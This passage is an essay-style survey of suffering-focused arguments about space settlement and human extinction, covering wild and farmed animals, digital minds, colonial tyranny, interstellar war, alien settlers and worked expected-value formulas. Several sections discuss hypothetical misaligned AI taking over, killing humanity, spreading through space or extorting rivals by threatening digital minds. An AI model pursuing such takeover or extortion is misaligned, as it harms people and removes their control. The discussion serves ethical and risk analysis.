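In the example with three futures, expansion multiplied both happiness and suffering by a thousand. Real settlement might produce a better or worse balance of the two, depending on which beings the settlers create and how they treat them. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, offers a framework for judging settlement without deciding for or against it in advance. He counts the welfare of every being capable of conscious experience, so a full assessment has to include animals and any machines that can feel.

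Caleb Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), written during a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, surveys ways settlement might go badly. It covers animals, which could suffer on farms or in the wild on many planets, as well as tyranny and war among human colonists, digital minds, simulated beings, and rival civilisations competing at the frontier. Peppiatt considers these risks hard to prevent and plausibly astronomical in scale, and concludes that humanity should not begin irreversible settlement until it can reliably contain them. The chapters on particular risks end with estimates of how much suffering each might involve, which Peppiatt offers only as illustrations. Readers can use such estimates to see how a risk grows with the number of planets or minds, but not to judge how likely it is.

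### Wild animals on new planets

People could bring wild animals to other planets in two ways. Terraforming means altering a planet until life from Earth can live there, for example by warming Mars and thickening its atmosphere before releasing plants and animals. Directed panspermia means sending probes with microbes to lifeless planets, in the hope that evolution will eventually produce a biosphere. The probes need no life support, so this might become possible before anyone can live near another star.

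Some people think humanity ought to spread life into space. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) makes an environmentalist case for expansion, based on values she finds in Earth's living world. Soryl and Sandberg (2025) note in *To seed or not to seed* that biocentric theories, which value life for its own sake, support attempting directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other worlds with life. Longtermists, who give great weight to the very long-run future, have mostly discussed what expansion would mean for people. Browning and Veit (2025) argue in *Longtermism and Animals* that they should consider animals too.

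The worry about animals starts with the fact that most of them die young. If a cod population is stable, only about two of the million young that one fish may produce survive to replace their parents. Nearly all the others die early, many from hunger, disease or predators. If newly hatched fish can suffer, a planet with oceans like Earth's would contain an enormous number of short, painful lives.

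*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an anonymous manuscript, argues in detail against seeding other planets with life. It sees no reason to expect animals there to suffer less than animals on Earth, since they would descend from Earth's organisms and Earth provides the only evidence about how sentient creatures fare in nature. It adds that pain evolved because it teaches animals to avoid injuries and predators. The manuscript also cites evidence that punishment generally steers behaviour more effectively than reward. If so, natural selection would tend to produce pain wherever it produced minds. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, also treats the suffering of future animals as a reason against seeding planets. He argues that evolution favours scarcity and conflict, which usually bring suffering.

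One objection is that if wild animals' lives are so bad that nobody should create more of them, perhaps people should also exterminate the ones on Earth, which seems monstrous. The anonymous author replies that it is wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, but nobody concludes that it would be right to kill orphans. Animals that already exist nearly always try to avoid death, and a society that tried to exterminate them might become crueller in other ways. Neither consideration is a reason to create new animals.

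A second defence of seeding is that nature may contain more pleasure than suffering. The anonymous author acknowledges that some researchers, including Browning and Veit in earlier work, have offered arguments that partly support this view, but considers the evidence too weak to rely on. The claim's meaning is also unclear. One person may think a turtle's enjoyment of her meals makes up for the early deaths of her siblings, while another may think no amount of pleasure makes up for burning alive in a wildfire. A small surplus of pleasure also might not justify creating beings who cannot consent to the risks and have no easy escape.

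Others might say that the value of living ecosystems makes up for the suffering in them. The anonymous author doubts that anyone could weigh such a value against pain, and finds it presumptuous to say that an animal ought to exist for the sake of something that makes no difference to how its life feels. People who place a very high value on life itself will not find this decisive, but it does show that they need to defend the suffering as well as the beauty of the result.

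The main doubt about this mechanism is whether terraforming will ever spread wild animals on a large scale. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates that terraforming would take at least thousands of years, while human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most. Digital minds do not need breathable air, so a terraformed planet might be of no use by the time it was ready. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, likewise thinks that superintelligent AI could make most questions about wild animals moot.

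This objection applies less to directed panspermia, because a small group could launch the probes without waiting for anyone to settle the planet. However, life on a seeded planet might never evolve beyond microbes. On Earth, about three billion years passed between the first microbes and the first animals.

### Farmed animals

Settlers might also take factory farming with them. If they wanted cheap meat and cared as little about animals as most buyers do now, the number of farmed animals would grow with the number of settlers, even if no one were unusually cruel. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, warn that continued indifference could make the use of animals worse in scale and in kind.

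In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates how many animals could be farmed. If 1,000 worlds each farmed 80 billion land animals a year, the total would be 80 trillion a year. A much larger scenario gives 8 × 10⁴⁶ animals over the whole future. At 80 billion a year, that would take 10³⁶ years of farming on a single planet, or the same amount spread over many planets. The total therefore depends far more on how many planets have farms, and for how long, than on anything known about farming. Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a 10 per cent chance of farms spreading between galaxies would be a moral emergency, and a tenth of 8 × 10⁴⁶ is still 8 × 10⁴⁵.

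Early settlers would have good reasons to eat plants. *Factory farming in a cosmic future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether they could live on dehydrated food sent from Earth, which might keep for five to seven years, along with potatoes and other hardy crops grown indoors. The post also includes the replies that launches fail and food spoils, so settlers would want to produce their own food, and that any animal products sent from Earth would require extra farms there.

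These replies show that settlement might increase farming even if no farm animals left Earth, but not that farming would spread to thousands of worlds. Gottlieb cites an estimate that building a settlement on Mars able to feed a million people would take at least a century. While food is that hard to produce, feeding crops to animals for meat would be a luxury. A civilisation advanced enough to reach other galaxies could probably grow meat without animals, and if its citizens were digital they would not eat at all. The largest estimates therefore depend on a civilisation having extremely advanced transport but still farming animals. That is possible, since people keep traditions long after they stop being efficient, but it seems less likely than smaller farms on a few worlds.

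### Digital minds

A computer can run as many copies of a program as its hardware and energy allow. If some programs can suffer, they could multiply much faster than any animal.

Tomasik describes several ways expansion into space might multiply suffering without anyone wanting it. Scientists might simulate evolution on millions of imaginary planets to learn what kinds of alien life are likely, and the simulated animals might feel the hunger and injuries the scientists were studying. Rival AI systems might prepare for a conflict by simulating many possible wars, including the soldiers, in enough detail to predict the results. Some people might simulate wilderness for its beauty or keep simulated pets.

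He is also concerned about what he calls suffering subroutines. An advanced AI system might contain vast numbers of smaller programs that learn from rewards and penalties. If one of these worked enough like the parts of a brain that produce pain, it might suffer whenever it received a penalty. A company or government that found such programs useful could use them widely without knowing or caring that they were in pain. The programs could not complain unless someone had given them a way to.

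Even if the first settlers had kind intentions, they might not prevent any of this, because they might not stay in control. Tomasik cites Bostrom's scenario in which efficient agents with no interest in fun or friendship outcompete those that still have human values. An AI system with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might also take over. Tomasik points out that even this could cause suffering, because a generally intelligent system would need mines, factories and laboratories, and might use sentient robots to run them or sentient creatures in its experiments.

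All of this assumes that software can be conscious, which nobody has established. Even if some software can be, a program may not suffer when it receives a numerical penalty. Efficient designs might also happen to avoid suffering. For example, an engineer forecasting a battle usually wants to know who wins, and may not need to simulate what each soldier feels. Tomasik concedes that better planning methods will probably replace the detailed simulations he describes, although he expects simulations of some kind to remain important. Digital suffering could therefore be anything from no danger to the largest one, depending on facts about consciousness that are still unknown.

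Ćirković, who defends space settlement as a lifeboat for humanity, objects that discussions of suffering in simulations leave out the happiness they could contain. He says this happiness would counterbalance the suffering even on the moral theories most averse to suffering. He is wrong about absolute negative utilitarianism and the lexical view, on which happiness cannot counterbalance suffering. His objection is stronger against negative-leaning views, which do require an estimate of both happiness and suffering.

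### Starlight and the number of minds

Tomasik's most general argument applies to any kind of being that can suffer. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that collected much more of that energy could support far more computation, and so presumably far more minds, than any biosphere does. Total suffering would then increase unless it became extremely rare or mild among those minds.

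A simple formula shows how rare or mild it would have to become. Let E be the energy a civilisation uses, n the number of minds that each unit of energy supports, and s the average suffering per mind. Total suffering is then

E × n × s.

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a civilisation collected all of the Sun's light and n stayed the same, E would be about two billion times as large as if people used all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Total suffering would then fall only if s dropped below one two-billionth of its former level. If one mind in every two billion suffered as much as the average mind had before, and the others didn't suffer at all, the total would be unchanged.

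However, n could fall if a civilisation used most of the available energy on machinery that feels nothing, or left most of it uncollected. If n fell far enough, total suffering could shrink even as energy use grew. The argument also does not show that the future would be bad on balance, because happiness might grow by the same factor or a larger one.

The formula applies even if no one leaves the solar system. Drescher discusses Dyson swarms, vast clouds of solar collectors around a star, and one around the Sun would be enough to increase E two-billionfold. This supports the view of Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, that the main danger is the technological capacity to create large amounts of suffering, rather than the size of the human population or settlement itself (*Thoughts on space colonisation*, 2020). He does not regard space exploration or small colonies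 as s-risks. He accepts that large-scale expansion could make matters worse by increasing the number of sentient beings, but expects economic and technological limits to remain important.

If Baumann is right, a treaty that kept humanity at home but allowed unlimited computing around the Sun would do little good, and a research station on Mars would be nothing to fear. Peppiatt similarly objects less to settlement within the solar system, where government may be more reliable, than to independent colonies around other stars. But someone would still have to govern the solar system well, because it has room for more minds than have ever lived on Earth. Interstellar settlement could multiply that number again, because the Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars.

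### Tyranny in the colonies

A settler on Mars would depend on machinery to breathe. Whoever controlled the air supply could threaten anyone who disobeyed, and the victims could not easily escape. Help from Earth would take months to arrive. If the rulers also had AI systems to watch everyone and enforce their orders, they might stay in power much longer than any dictator has. Their colony could then found others ruled the same way.

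According to a *Dark Skies Book Review* on LessWrong, the political scientist Daniel Deudney predicts in his book *Dark Skies* that space colonies will be more despotic than an Earth that gives up expansion. The colonies' founders may also be ill-suited to democracy. Insights' *Before We Colonise Mars, Let’s Fix Earth*, a review of the philosopher Ben Bramble's book *Lunacy*, includes the remark that it is "inconceivable" that billionaires used to giving orders would fit into a democratic space society. That is a reasonable worry about the first years of a settlement, but it is weak evidence about who would rule a century later.

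Tyranny would be an s-risk only if it were both vast and severe. A cruel regime over ten thousand people in a dome would be horrific, but Earth has already seen much larger ones. The danger grows if the regime can copy itself across many worlds, or if it rules digital people who cannot die or escape. Distance would make such an empire harder to control, since a ruler who waits years for news cannot easily stop a revolt. Space might also give dissidents somewhere to go. The argument that expansion could lead to vast tyranny therefore depends more on whether AI could keep a distant government loyal to its founders than on the hardships of life on Mars.

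### War between distant settlements

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to endless conflict. As people adapted to different worlds, they would split into many species with their own cultures, politics and religions. Thomas Hobbes thought that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another, and may strike first because they expect an attack. A strong government can keep the peace in one country, but even light takes years to travel between stars, so a cosmic police force would usually arrive too late. Torres concludes that spacefaring civilisations would "wallow in perpetual anxiety" whenever they were not fighting.

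According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space (2018)*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres also rejects Bostrom's Maxipok rule and prefers maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under maximin, people should stay home if the worst result of expansion is a galaxy at war and the worst result of staying is less terrible.

In his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), Ćirković calls Torres's paper the best of the arguments against colonisation, but thinks it treats distant descendants too much like present-day humans. Natural selection made humans aggressive and territorial. Uploaded minds, people who live as software, could copy themselves easily and would have no genes to pass on, so they might lose these drives. Ćirković grants that they could still quarrel over goals or ideologies, but he thinks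 anyone who predicts war for that reason has to show that such quarrels cause aggression.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because natural selection can act without genes. If some digital minds copy themselves eagerly and seize resources while others do not, the eager ones will eventually outnumber the rest. A society might prevent this with rules about copying, but an authority would have to enforce them, and Torres doubts that any authority could do so across interstellar distances.

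Ćirković's practical points about war are stronger. An attacking fleet would need years or centuries to arrive, while the defenders would be at home with all their resources and could destroy anything worth stealing. Anyone who wanted energy could get it from billions of undefended stars instead. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The operation would last tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy ample time to prepare.

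Ćirković's argument about plunder would not reassure Bramble, who, according to Insights, thinks people fight for domination and glory as well as for resources. Ćirković admits that a fanatical movement might attack against the odds, but he expects it would find it easier to spread its beliefs by broadcasting than by conquest, and he observes that religions today spread through television preachers rather than crusades. Even so, a war could cause enormous suffering without destroying a galaxy. Deudney worries, for example, about biological weapons. Among humans, someone who releases a deadly disease risks catching it, but that risk would disappear if the enemy had become a different species. The *Dark Skies Book Review* includes the objection that this danger is not new, because smallpox devastated the peoples of the Americas even though they belonged to the same species as the Europeans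 who brought it.

Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating every kind of settlement alike. A message crosses the solar system in minutes or hours. Messages between neighbouring stars would take years or decades, and he compares the longer of these delays with those that ancient empires coped with. Delays would reach thousands or millions of years only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies. He therefore thinks Torres gives no good reason to expect a colony on Mars to cause the speciation and war that might follow from settling the galaxy. This fits Baumann's view that small colonies are not the problem.

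Torres and Ćirković disagree most deeply about diversity. Advanced technology could produce many kinds of people on Earth too, where enemies would be much easier to reach. Ćirković argues that if diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning supports suppressing it everywhere, by force if necessary. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and thinks that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres had described the loss of some freedoms under a common authority as a minor drawback, but Ćirković regards losing the freedom to diversify as comparable to death, or worse. A ruler powerful enough to prevent all wars between settlements could also create the kind of tyranny that Peppiatt and Deudney fear.

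Most of Ćirković's arguments make interstellar war less probable, but under maximin its probability does not matter, because a galactic war counts as the worst case if it is possible at all. To refute Torres on those terms, Ćirković has to show that staying home could turn out just as badly, so he suggests that aliens might otherwise fill the galaxy and attack a defenceless Earth. The practical arguments matter more to people who do not follow maximin, and they suggest that war between star systems would be slow and rare. Not every war would be an s-risk, either. A war that destroyed a settlement in seconds might cause little suffering compared with one in which captors kept billions of digital prisoners alive to punish or threaten their enemies.

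### Would an advanced civilisation remove most suffering?

Optimists can accept that these mechanisms are possible and still expect them to fade. Most suffering that people cause is a by-product of something else they want, such as meat or the results of laboratory experiments. Advanced technology might provide both without the suffering. A civilisation that could design minds might give them useful warning signals that did not hurt. If preventing suffering required little sacrifice, even mild compassion might be enough to ensure that people did so.

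Tomasik finds this partly convincing. For example, he says people might discover that ordinary physical processes involve suffering. If someone found a way to change those processes without losing much else, most people would probably support it. He also thinks that a society that reflected carefully on its values might come to care more about suffering. But intelligence does not guarantee compassion, since many clever people eat meat although they know what happens on farms. He adds that powerful agents gain little by caring about weak ones unless strong social pressures make them do so. He also expects that most people who gained vast computing power would use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

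Total suffering could rise even if the optimists are right about progress. If a civilisation reduced average suffering a thousandfold but created two billion times as many minds, there would be two million times as much suffering as before.

Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. He gives this figure as a personal judgement, not derived from a model, in an essay first written in 2011 and last updated in 2019. It covers only suffering, leaving out happiness and anything suffering-focused people might gain by bargaining with supporters of expansion. He allows for surprises in both directions, including discoveries nobody has yet imagined.

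The other 30 per cent is the chance that settlers would prevent at least as much suffering as they caused. These probabilities alone do not settle whether expansion is worth the risk, because the amounts of suffering prevented and caused could differ greatly. Settlers can prevent only suffering that would otherwise exist, while the amount they could add is limited mainly by how much energy they collect and how they use it.

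## Would human extinction in fact lead to less suffering?

In the example with three futures, extinction scored zero only because the example left out animals and aliens. If humanity died out, wild animals would probably go on living and dying on Earth, and another civilisation might eventually settle the parts of space that humans would otherwise have reached. Someone who opposes a survival guarantee because of suffering therefore has to compare a future with humans to what would happen without them.

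Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that this comparison favours human survival more than it first appears to. They accept that settling space looks bad in itself from a strongly suffering-focused view, but they think that other civilisations or uncontrolled AI might spread through space instead and do worse, and that humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a long critique of their article, grants that both possibilities count in favour of survival, but doubts that they are enough to make it the better outcome from a suffering-focused view.

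### Who might come after humanity?

Some animals would probably survive whatever killed humanity, unless the cause was a cosmic disaster, certain kinds of nanotechnology, or a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend). Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which might be long enough for another species to develop technology and leave the planet. Aliens might also arrive. DiGiovanni cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough guess of a 30 per cent chance that non-humans would settle space if humans went extinct.

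Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to be worse than humans because what people would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain. They imagine Ana, who thinks human expansion would be bad. If alien expansion would be even worse, she should become less opposed to human survival, because extinction might not leave the universe empty as she had hoped. Chris, who thinks human expansion would be good, has less reason to change his mind. He might think aliens would do harm, or only that they would do less good than humans.

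They also put the argument into algebra. Let V be the value that human expansion would create and D the disvalue. If humans die out, others expand with probability p. The others' ratio of value to disvalue is r times the human ratio, and they create a times as much value and disvalue in total, where r and a both lie between 0 and 1. The expected value of human extinction is then

p × a × (V + D) × (rV/D − 1) ÷ (rV/D + 1).

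Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 1 and D is 2, so human expansion is worth −1. Let p be 0.3, r be 0.5 and a be 1. The others would create 0.6 units of value and 2.4 of disvalue, a net −1.8, and a 30 per cent chance of that is worth −0.54. Ana would still prefer extinction, but by 0.46 instead of 1. If she were a milder pessimist and put V at 1.6, human expansion would be worth −0.4 and extinction about −0.46, so the argument would change her preference from extinction to survival.

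This argument cannot change the mind of an absolute negative utilitarian, at least on these assumptions. For someone who counts only suffering, V is zero, and the formula reduces to −p × a × D. Since neither p nor a can exceed 1, extinction never leads to more suffering than human expansion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz keep a at or below 1 because they expect civilisations with alien values to fill space mostly with things that people would find neither good nor bad. A pessimist could reject that assumption, because a civilisation indifferent to suffering might create more of it than humans would.

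DiGiovanni allows for this by letting x stand for how many times worse non-human expansion would be than human expansion, per region of space and unit of time. Someone who thinks human expansion is bad should prefer survival only if x is greater than 1 ÷ p. If p is 30 per cent, non-human settlers would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as human ones. DiGiovanni thinks even this test favours survival. A new species on Earth would probably need millions of years to reach humanity's level of technology, and aliens might need billions. Settlers who started later could reach less of the universe, because its expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of range.

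Nobody has good evidence about x, since humans are the only known species that might settle space. DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers, and partly to other animals. They have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for primates. If impartial concern grows out of cooperation and reflection, aliens might develop about as much of it as humans have, but humans might be exceptional if it depends on accidents of culture. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves mention that a species like intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans and so be less likely to lose control of its AI, which would count against humans.

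Civilisations that consider how much suffering they might cause will probably expand more slowly than those that don't, so the first to settle any region may tend to be those that care least. This selection effect is a reason to fear aliens, but it could also occur among humanity's own descendants.

### How likely would aliens have to be?

Tomasik starts from assumptions favourable to humans. He supposes that, counting only suffering, expansion guided by compassionate human values would be worth −0.5 and alien expansion −1. P is the probability that aliens settle the region later if Earth's civilisation does not. If compassionate people were sure to stay in control, human expansion would be better whenever P was greater than 0.5.

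They might lose control, however, to a rogue AI or to ruthless competitors. Tomasik calls the probability of this Q and assumes that the result would be as bad as alien expansion. With Q at 0.5, the expected value of expansion from Earth is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75.

If Earth's civilisation does not expand, the expected value is −1 × P. Expansion from Earth is therefore better only if P is greater than 0.75. The table shows how this threshold changes with Q if the other numbers stay the same.

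| Chance that human values lose control (Q) | Value of expansion from Earth | Human expansion is better if P is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.90 | 0.90 |

Making the compassionate outcome better lowers the threshold less than one might expect. If that outcome were worth −0.1 instead of −0.5, and Q stayed at 0.5, the threshold would still be 0.55, because the even chance of losing control accounts for 0.5 of it. At that value of Q, the threshold would fall well below 0.5 only if compassionate humans prevented more suffering than they caused. If their expansion were worth +0.5, for example, the threshold would be 0.25.

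Tomasik also considers a version where a rogue AI could be better or worse than aliens, and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With Q at 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 if a rogue AI would cause no suffering, 0.75 if it would be as bad as aliens who kept control, and about 0.83 if it would be twice as bad. The threshold rises because expansion from Earth risks a rogue AI straight away, whereas the risk of an alien one arises only if aliens come.

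He finds it hard to believe that P is above 75 per cent, given the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of aliens in a vast and old universe. One explanation is that planets suitable for complex life are extremely rare, which would make P low. But DiGiovanni points out that some models of how civilisations spread, including one by the economist Robin Hanson, predict a high P. Informed people could therefore put P on either side of most of the thresholds in the table.

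The value of −1 for aliens is also a guess. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation, partly because they seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. But humans would also be more likely to create minds like their own, whose suffering people would most readily recognise. An AI built by aliens might fill the same space with machinery that felt nothing. If so, alien expansion could be better, and a high P would count against human expansion.

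The calculation also assumes that settlers from Earth would keep the aliens out, but the two civilisations might meet instead. Lukas Gloor warns in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021) that an encounter between AI systems from different civilisations could lead to conflict or extortion that causes tremendous suffering.

Only expansion into space could pre-empt aliens. If people survived but never left Earth, aliens would be as free to settle the galaxy as if humanity had died out. The calculation about aliens is therefore relevant to the charter clause's guarantee of expansion. Survival alone might still stop another species on Earth from developing its own technological civilisation.

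### Extinction by AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and that a misaligned AI might settle space itself. Unlike a pandemic, an AI system that killed everyone would still be running afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with more energy and materials, so a capable system would have reason to spread even if nobody had asked it to.

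Tomasik finds it hard to see how a system too simple to do this, one that would cover the Earth with paperclips and then stop, could kill all humans. It would be deadly and destabilising but survivable, like other disasters. A system able to outwit all of humanity would probably be generally intelligent, and its laboratories and robots might contain minds that suffer.

In this case the probability of a replacement is close to 1. Let h be the suffering that AI-controlled expansion would cause, and keep the figure of 0.5 for expansion under compassionate humans. If the AI takes over now, expected suffering is h. If humanity survives this threat but has a probability Q of losing control to a similar system later, expected suffering is Q × h + (1 − Q) × 0.5. As long as Q is below 1, survival leads to less suffering exactly when h is greater than 0.5, meaning that an AI indifferent to suffering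 would cause more of it than compassionate humans would.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly every moral view would prefer the humans. Gloor gives a reason that suffering-focused people can share. An AI that put even some weight on suffering could run fewer or less detailed simulations, and could make its robots happier even if that made them slightly less efficient. An indifferent AI would create suffering minds for the slightest benefit to its goals.

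DiGiovanni is less sure, and tentatively finds it plausible that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans. Tomasik thinks it could cause more or less, depending on the AI's goal. A system built to minimise something, such as cancer or death, might cause less suffering than one built to produce as much of something as possible.

Gloor also worries about near misses, in which engineers almost succeed in giving an AI human values. An AI that tried to create as many happy minds as possible, but misunderstood happiness, could create vast numbers of minds in conditions that made some of them miserable, whereas an AI that wanted paperclips would have no reason to create so many minds. A hostile system might also threaten to torture digital people to make an AI with human values give up its resources, which would be pointless if the AI didn't care about them. Gloor concludes that,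 from a suffering-focused perspective, work on aligning AI with human values is roughly neutral or slightly positive when researchers pay little attention to such failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them.

Preventing extinction by AI and preventing extinction by disease can have opposite effects on suffering. If governments kept a survival guarantee mainly by stopping dangerous AI systems, they might prevent an indifferent AI system from spreading through space, whereas keeping it mainly by building shelters against pandemics might make human expansion more likely without preventing any expansion by AI.

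### Catastrophes that humanity survives

Even the worst pandemic or nuclear war would probably leave some people alive. Gloor estimated that a large catastrophe of either kind is about 80 to 90 per cent likely to delay expansion into space without preventing it. Survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals, and metals already mined. They might have less fossil fuel, but slow growth could still rebuild an advanced economy, and if one attempt failed there would be time for others. Gloor says he knows less about this than about the rest of his argument and relies largely on people who have studied recovery more closely.

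The delay would matter little, for the reason Bostrom gave, but the second civilisation might behave differently from the first. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that survivors might have harsher values, and that rival states competing for scarce resources might rush to build powerful AI without enough care. They estimate that preventing such lasting damage is about half as important in the long run as preventing extinction.

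Gloor's estimate can be used to calculate how much worse the second civilisation would have to be. Suppose that expansion without a catastrophe would cause 100 units of suffering, and that a catastrophe leaves an 80 per cent chance of eventual expansion. The rebuilt civilisation's expansion would have to cause more than 125 units for the catastrophe to increase expected suffering, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. With a 90 per cent chance of recovery, the threshold is about 111 units. Preventing the catastrophe therefore reduces long-term suffering only if expansion after a collapse would be at least 11 to 25 per cent worse. This calculation leaves out the suffering of those who live through the disaster, which would be immense by ordinary standards but small compared with the suffering that might follow if people settled other stars.

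A rebuilt civilisation could easily be 25 per cent worse, but it could also be better. Gloor thought it would more likely than not be worse. He still tentatively judged that preventing these disasters was not a promising way for suffering-focused people to reduce future suffering, because the improvement in civilisation's quality would not make up for the greater chance of expansion. DiGiovanni leans slightly the other way on catastrophes that would destroy global cooperation, and thinks preventing those could be worthwhile.

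Brian Tomasik once thought that preventing catastrophes might well be good for someone who cares only about suffering. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he became less hopeful because he had come to think that some threats, such as a malicious use of biotechnology, carried a significant risk of killing everyone as well as of causing chaos. The more likely a threat is to cause extinction, the less a suffering-focused person gains by preventing it.

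### Rescuing others

Someone who wants to reduce suffering might want humans to reach other planets to help whoever is already suffering there. The philosopher David Pearce calls such projects cosmic rescue missions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider alien animals, but also the possibility that people might discover that basic physical processes involve some kind of experience, or that there are other things worth caring about that nobody has yet imagined. They point out that concern for wild animals and for people in the distant future is fairly recent.

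They offer a rough estimate, which they call wild guesses. They assume:

- a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains many beings or things that people would care about on reflection;
- that in this case a quarter of altruistic effort would go to relieving suffering and other harms, with the rest going to create new good things;
- that future people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones, such as cruelty.

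If 2.5 per cent of the relevant resources go to opposed aims, the share spent on relieving existing suffering is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.975, or about 5 per cent. Human expansion would then relieve twice as much suffering as it created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because there may be too little suffering within reach to use so many resources.

DiGiovanni accepts the other numbers but thinks the ratio of 40 to 1 is far too optimistic and should be 10 to 1 at most. At 10 to 1, spending that creates suffering would rise to 10 per cent and spending that relieves it would fall to 4.5 per cent, so humans would do more harm than good. The two shares are equal at a ratio of 21 to 1. Both 10 and 40 are guesses, because nobody can measure the ratio for people who do not yet exist.

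DiGiovanni gives a lower ratio because people who sincerely want to help might still increase suffering. People who value life for its own sake may think they are helping an alien species by greatly increasing its numbers. A larger problem is that Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figure for new suffering covers only what people spend on aims directly opposed to altruism. It leaves out suffering that people might cause as a by-product of pursuing something else, as factory farmers do now, and most of the ways in which expansion could multiply suffering are of that kind. If such by-products created even 3 per cent as much suffering as the relevant resources could create or relieve, the total would pass 5 per cent and the advantage would disappear, even if the ratio stayed at 40 to 1.

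Tomasik also has practical doubts. Nobody has found any aliens, and most alien life might resemble bacteria or plants and feel nothing. Environmentalists might insist on leaving alien habitats alone. Sending out small capsules that start life would also be easier than sending probes that could improve the lives of creatures nobody had studied. He thinks there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, on reflection, he would see suffering in a large part of the physical world. But he expects that people who came to care about these physical processes would be more likely to make them livelier than quieter.

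DiGiovanni concedes that an advanced civilisation could help with little effort, or even by accident, if it mined planets where animals would otherwise have suffered, and that this chance of rescue makes human survival look better. But people can help beings on other planets only if they or their machines can travel there, so the argument also favours permitting some expansion and gives little support to a promise of survival on Earth alone.

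### The animals left behind

Wild animal suffering is an argument for human survival even if humans never leave Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite figures from Tomasik that put the number of wild vertebrates at about 10,000 for every human, and the number of insects and spiders at no less than 100 million. Humanity's largest effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. If most of their lives contain more suffering than happiness, human extinction could lead to more suffering, because forests would regrow and animals would fill the land people had left.

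Extinction would also end factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the effect on wild animals to matter more, because there are so many of them and because factory farming may not last indefinitely. That judgement depends heavily on how much small animals count. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a settled universe that resembled today's world, they found it good overall if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and bad if they used the square root of that number, which gives insects more weight. The choice of weighting could also affect whether regrown forests are judged to contain more suffering than the farms they replaced.

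If people survived, they might reduce the suffering of wild animals in ways other than taking away their habitats. They already vaccinate some wild animals against disease, and with better biotechnology they might prevent much of the hunger and parasitism that now seem unavoidable. Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, stresses that only humans or their successors could phase out the cruelties of the living world. After human extinction, those cruelties might continue for hundreds of millions of years.

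DiGiovanni calls the suffering of wild animals one of the strongest reasons to favour human survival on a suffering-focused view. But he doubts that people would help these animals just because it had become convenient. Cheap meat substitutes might end factory farming without much moral effort, whereas reforming nature would take a large, deliberate project that many environmentalists, and even many vegans, would oppose. Forests are already regrowing in some rich countries, and governments may plant more to absorb carbon dioxide.

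He also weighs the possible benefits on Earth against the risk of spreading wildlife elsewhere. If there is even a one in a million chance that surviving humans would create the equivalent of a million wild planets, real or simulated, the expected result is one additional planet full of wild animals. That would cancel the benefit even if people ended all wild-animal suffering on Earth. Someone who thinks the chance is much smaller would reach the opposite conclusion, provided that people did a great deal for animals on Earth. DiGiovanni adds that machines without feelings might one day look after wild animals, so humans would not have to stay to do it, though they would presumably have to survive long enough to build the machines.

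### Not knowing the sign

Whether extinction would lead to less suffering depends mostly on who would settle space if humans did not, and on whether those settlers would be worse than the people or machines that end up in charge of a human future. For someone who cares about total suffering, the effects on animals on Earth could change the answer only if hardly anyone, human or not, ever settled space. Someone who thinks that enough happiness can outweigh suffering would also need to consider how happy the settlers would be. Some people who are not suffering-focused also doubt that the expected value of human expansion is highly positive, and the Sentience Institute, in a survey of the arguments, reports that such doubt is growing.

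Most of the people who have examined this question most closely from a suffering-focused perspective call their conclusions tentative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even someone with the combination of moral views least favourable to preventing extinction should probably regard efforts to prevent it as roughly neutral, though preventing extinction by AI is a likely exception. Tomasik does not support work against threats other than AI. Pearce finds the answer "far from obvious".

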